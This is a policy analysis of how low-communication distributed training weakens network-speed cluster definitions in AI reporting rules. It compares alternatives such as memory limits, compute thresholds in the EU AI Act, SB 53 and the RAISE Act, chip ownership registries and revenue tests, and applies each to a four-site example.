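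In 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that splitting runs would undermine rules of this kind. He was thinking in particular of rules that make data centers check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. Ball argued that anyone who wants to avoid the check can use the threshold to work out how small each piece of the run has to be. Splitting the run into three or four pieces might be enough.

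This is a strong argument against thresholds that apply to one facility at a time, such as the order's definition of a cluster. It is weaker against thresholds for whole training runs, because splitting a run of 10^26 operations across sites doesn't change the total. But when a developer splits a run, the government loses a second party, the data center or cloud company, that could reveal a failure to report.

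Ball wrote that nobody knew whether a run could span data centers with different owners, how far apart they could be, or whether different types of chips could work together. Covenant-72B has since shown that a run can span different owners, and Google's run across four US regions has shown that distance need not slow training down. Both runs were small compared with those for leading models, so his doubts still apply to the largest runs.

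Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think the fears are overstated. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they said that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a leading model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Cloud companies already know how much computing power their customers use, and could share that information to spot a customer who splits a training run among several providers.

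None of this depends on how fast the sites can communicate, so DiLoCo leaves it largely intact. The article also argues that small sites would need huge amounts of new fiber, and that the construction would be easy to see. That argument does depend on communication speed, and it holds for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan but not for a run that needs only a few Gbit/s between sites. Heim and Pilz's case is therefore a good reason to think governments can still find the largest developers, but it supports tracking who owns and rents chips, not a definition based on network speed.

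Kryś and colleagues are more worried that someone could divide a training run among cloud providers so that each part stays below a threshold. They call this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. They believe low-communication training makes it much more feasible, and that detecting it will be difficult unless providers share information. They think work on customer checks and on monitoring what customers run is moving too slowly. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

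Kryś and colleagues agree with Heim and Pilz that the number of chips matters. DiLoCo lets a developer spread its chips across more places, but the developer still needs at least as many of them. The largest companies can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects discover and apply it to far more hardware, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. Heim and Pilz are mostly concerned with who can reach the frontier, while Kryś and colleagues also consider what happens behind it.

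The second concern grows if models well below the frontier become dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says training thresholds work only if advanced models require large clusters that someone monitors and models below the threshold remain harmless. DiLoCo threatens only the first condition, but cheaper and more efficient training threatens the second even if every run stays in one building. That threat was also one of Ball's original objections to thresholds.

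*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect leading training runs physically if distributed training continues to scale. That is a large assumption. The paper draws on evidence about models of about 10 billion parameters from Kryś and colleagues, who say it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier.

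Reinforcement learning could weaken the networking criterion sooner. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and the machines doing this can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way using more than 800 groups of machines across the internet. Producing the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model.

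*Transformer* raises the same point as the main caveat to Heim and Pilz's argument, since companies that do more reinforcement learning may need huge sites or large fiber projects less. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in the article that nobody yet understood this kind of training well. But the machines that produce attempts never needed to exchange updates with each other at every step, so a minimum network speed would be a poor test for that part of the work even without DiLoCo.

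## Other ways to define what must be reported

If connection speed no longer identifies the machines that can train one model together, regulators need another criterion. The alternatives differ in what they cover and in what information officials would need to apply them.

### Machines that work together

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the nonprofit MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put all but the smallest clusters under international monitoring. The original draft covers chips with more combined capacity than 16 H100s if they meet any one of three conditions:

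- they are physically co-located;
- the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The draft joins its conditions with "or", so machines need to meet only one of them, whereas the 2023 order required machines to meet all of its criteria. Two distant houses with ten H100s each, training one model over a slow home internet connection, would count as one cluster of 20 chips under the third condition. The draft also covers machines that never exchange data. Two unrelated companies with ten H100s each in one building would meet the first condition, because the definition does not mention ownership.

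Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because so few chips, running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The 25 Gbit/s figure is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident.

The third condition covers DiLoCo, but it is hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that someone caught with a small group of chips could deny doing anything prohibited. Network traffic might not disprove the denial. In Rahman's simulation, a run of more than 10^25 operations needs less than 40 Mbit/s per site, below the average upload speed of a US household. Most internet traffic is also encrypted, so officials would see only its volume and destination. Kryś and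 colleagues note that the machines training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could delay exchanges further to make the pattern harder to spot. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but Rahman rates such monitoring as very ineffective.

These problems matter most for a treaty that has to detect cheating. The 2023 order relied on self-reporting by companies, and an operator knows whether its own sites are training one model. A test of joint use could therefore work reasonably well in a domestic reporting rule, as long as someone occasionally checks the reports.

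### Memory

In April 2026, MIRI extended the draft's definition to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model that can be trained, because each DiLoCo island normally holds a full copy. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. For example, 50 A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they stayed within the original limit, but they have 4,000 GB, about three times as much memory. Rahman estimates that the new limit reduces the size of the largest model an unregistered site can train, from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

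A developer who runs into this limit has two poor options. It can train a small model on far more data than the model can use efficiently, or it can split a larger model across several sites, which then have to exchange intermediate results during every training step. Rahman calculates that an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about 50 percent more. MIRI had said in an announcement a month earlier that secretly training a leading model would cost nearly twice as much.

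The amendment makes larger secret runs harder but does not raise the cost of breaking the treaty's own training limit of 10^24 operations. Rahman's cheapest way to exceed that limit uses two sites with 16 H100s each and costs $1.6 million. Each site has exactly 1,280 GB of memory, which is within the amended definition's limits.

An inspector applying a memory test only has to identify and count the chips at a site, whatever their owner uses them for. Finding the site is harder. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably easy to find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. *The Closing Window* considers a memory limit a possible answer to distributed training, but warns that lowering the permitted cluster size further would make tracking more intrusive.

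Rahman expects little burden on ordinary owners, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. Newer chips weaken this argument, because each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system has 192 GB by Rahman's figures, so seven of them exceed the limit. Universities would also be affected. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that most had at best a few hundred AI chips, which is far more than 16.

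Under the treaty, these owners would have to keep their chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and get approval before moving them. Some might have to send their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. A rule that only required reporting would burden each owner less, but it would still apply to many more organizations than the maximum of 15 that BIS expected in 2024.

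### The total computing behind a model

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York rely on the number of operations used to train a model, so they do not need to define a cluster.

| Law | Training compute | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Since January 2026 |
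| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | From January 1, 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above the threshold is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider must notify the EU's AI Office without delay, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

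None of the three laws uses a networking test to define which models it covers. Federal rules with other purposes, such as export controls on chips, could still include one.

A developer gains nothing under these laws by splitting a run across sites. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are especially easy to spread over many machines. New York's law has the same wording.

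On the other hand, officials learn nothing about hardware that a company has not yet used for a large run. The final text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not the location or capacity of their machines. Officials also depend on the developer's own count of operations, unless a cloud company or an employee can confirm it. California has recognized this problem, and from January 2027 its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

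These thresholds also become outdated, though for a different reason than a minimum network speed does. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### All the chips under one owner or customer

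A rule could also add up the computing capacity of all the chips that one company controls, wherever they are, and require a report if the total exceeds 10^20 operations per second. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's proposals in Transformer to track chip purchases and share information among cloud providers point to this kind of definition. The rule would have to include subsidiaries, because otherwise an owner could avoid reporting by dividing the chips among several companies. The California and New York laws already add up the revenue of all companies under common control.

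This definition would cover a single owner with many small sites. It would also count chips that only answer users' questions, but the 2023 order already counted such chips if they were in a large enough cluster. It would miss a project with many independent owners, like Covenant-72B.

Officials would need reliable records of sales and transfers. Rahman recommends a registry in which owners report when they acquire, transfer or retire chips, combined with a way to check locations. A chip would respond to a coded message from a server at a known place, and the response time would limit how far away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Current chips lack this feature, and it could not be added to many chips already in use. An operator could also add old, unregistered chips to a run, because Decoupled DiLoCo can combine different types. However, a run over slow links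 wastes some computing power, so it needs more chips in total, and officials using a registry would have more chips to find.

For rented chips, the problem is recognizing the same customer at several cloud companies. Sharing customer lists would solve this only if the companies also checked who was behind each account, since a customer could use a different company name with each provider.

### Connections and memory inside the server

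Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could include criteria for the networking equipment inside each server and for the bandwidth and latency of the chips' memory (how fast data moves in and out of it, and how long each request takes). DiLoCo does not reduce these hardware requirements within an island.

An official could apply such a test to a product's specifications before the product is sold, without knowing where it will go. But the specifications do not include how many chips a buyer already has, so this test cannot define a reportable cluster on its own. It could help officials decide which chips count toward an owner's total.

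A minimum speed inside the server might also go out of date in the same way as the 100 Gbit/s threshold. This would happen if developers could reduce communication between chips by a similar amount when they split a single model among them, which is the task that requires the fastest links. Kryś and colleagues say it is still an open question whether they could.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that restrictions on links between servers are increasingly questionable, since large-scale training can now use about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Rahman expects that a proposed chip feature would block DiLoCo by allowing high-speed communication only within an approved group of chips. That seems doubtful, because DiLoCo's exchanges between islands don't need high speed.

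### Revenue, cost and the case against regulating models

Some laws also base duties on the developer's size. California and New York impose their fullest duties on developers that pass the 10^26 threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller developers above the threshold must still publish a basic report when they release a model.

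A company's revenue is easy to check in its accounts and does not depend on how the company trains its models. But revenue is a poor sign of what the company can build, since a well-funded startup may have bought thousands of chips before it sells anything. The California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose serious risks in the future and could require another law.

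The first version of New York's RAISE Act used cost instead. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with the revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. Ball observed that a cost test raises the computing threshold automatically as prices fall.

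Under a cost test, splitting a training run across sites could also push it over the threshold, an advantage that the test's supporters may not have intended. Rahman estimates that training over 100 Mbit/s connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. However, officials would have to decide how much of the price of a company's chips to assign to each run, which leaves room for companies to understate their costs.

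Ball objects to regulating by model at all. He argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper, while a rising one lets through models as capable as those it used to cover. He also fears that attempts to control AI development would drive much of it underground, as the "War on Drugs" did with narcotics. He would prefer governments to build institutions that can cope with AI once it exists. His case is stronger against licenses or bans than against reporting, and he called the order's thresholds a "plausible first draft" for getting the leading companies to talk to the government.

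### The four sites under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the operator with four sites, which each have a capacity of 4 × 10^19 operations per second and are connected by 5 Gbit/s lines. MIRI's draft covers every site, but only because its threshold is so low that each site has about 2,500 times the permitted capacity. The table therefore also shows the joint-use test with the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The training times assume that the chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed and that splitting the run does not reduce efficiency.

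| Definition | Is the operator covered? | Reason or missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and 2024 proposal | No | Each site is a separate cluster below 10^20 |
| MIRI's 2025 draft | Yes | Each site exceeds 16 H100s on its own |
| Joint use, with a threshold of 10^20 | Depends | Whether the sites work on the same job |
| More than 1,280 GB of memory | Yes | At 80 GB per H100, each site has about 3.2 million GB |
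| EU AI Act | Depends | Whether a run exceeds 10^25 operations (about 2 days on all four sites) and the model enters the EU market |
| SB 53 | Depends | Whether the operator trains, or sets out to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (about 18 days) |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Depends | The same, and whether anyone develops, deploys or operates the model in New York |
| Chips by owner, with a threshold of 10^20 | Depends | Whether the operator owns the chips or rents them |
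| Chips by cloud customer, with a threshold of 10^20 | Depends | Whether the operator rents the chips and, if it uses several providers, whether they share records |
| Server links and memory speed | Depends | Which chips and servers the sites use; the test applies to products, not clusters |
| Revenue above $500 million | Depends | The operator's revenue, including affiliates |
| Training cost above $100 million | Depends | What the operator spends on training |
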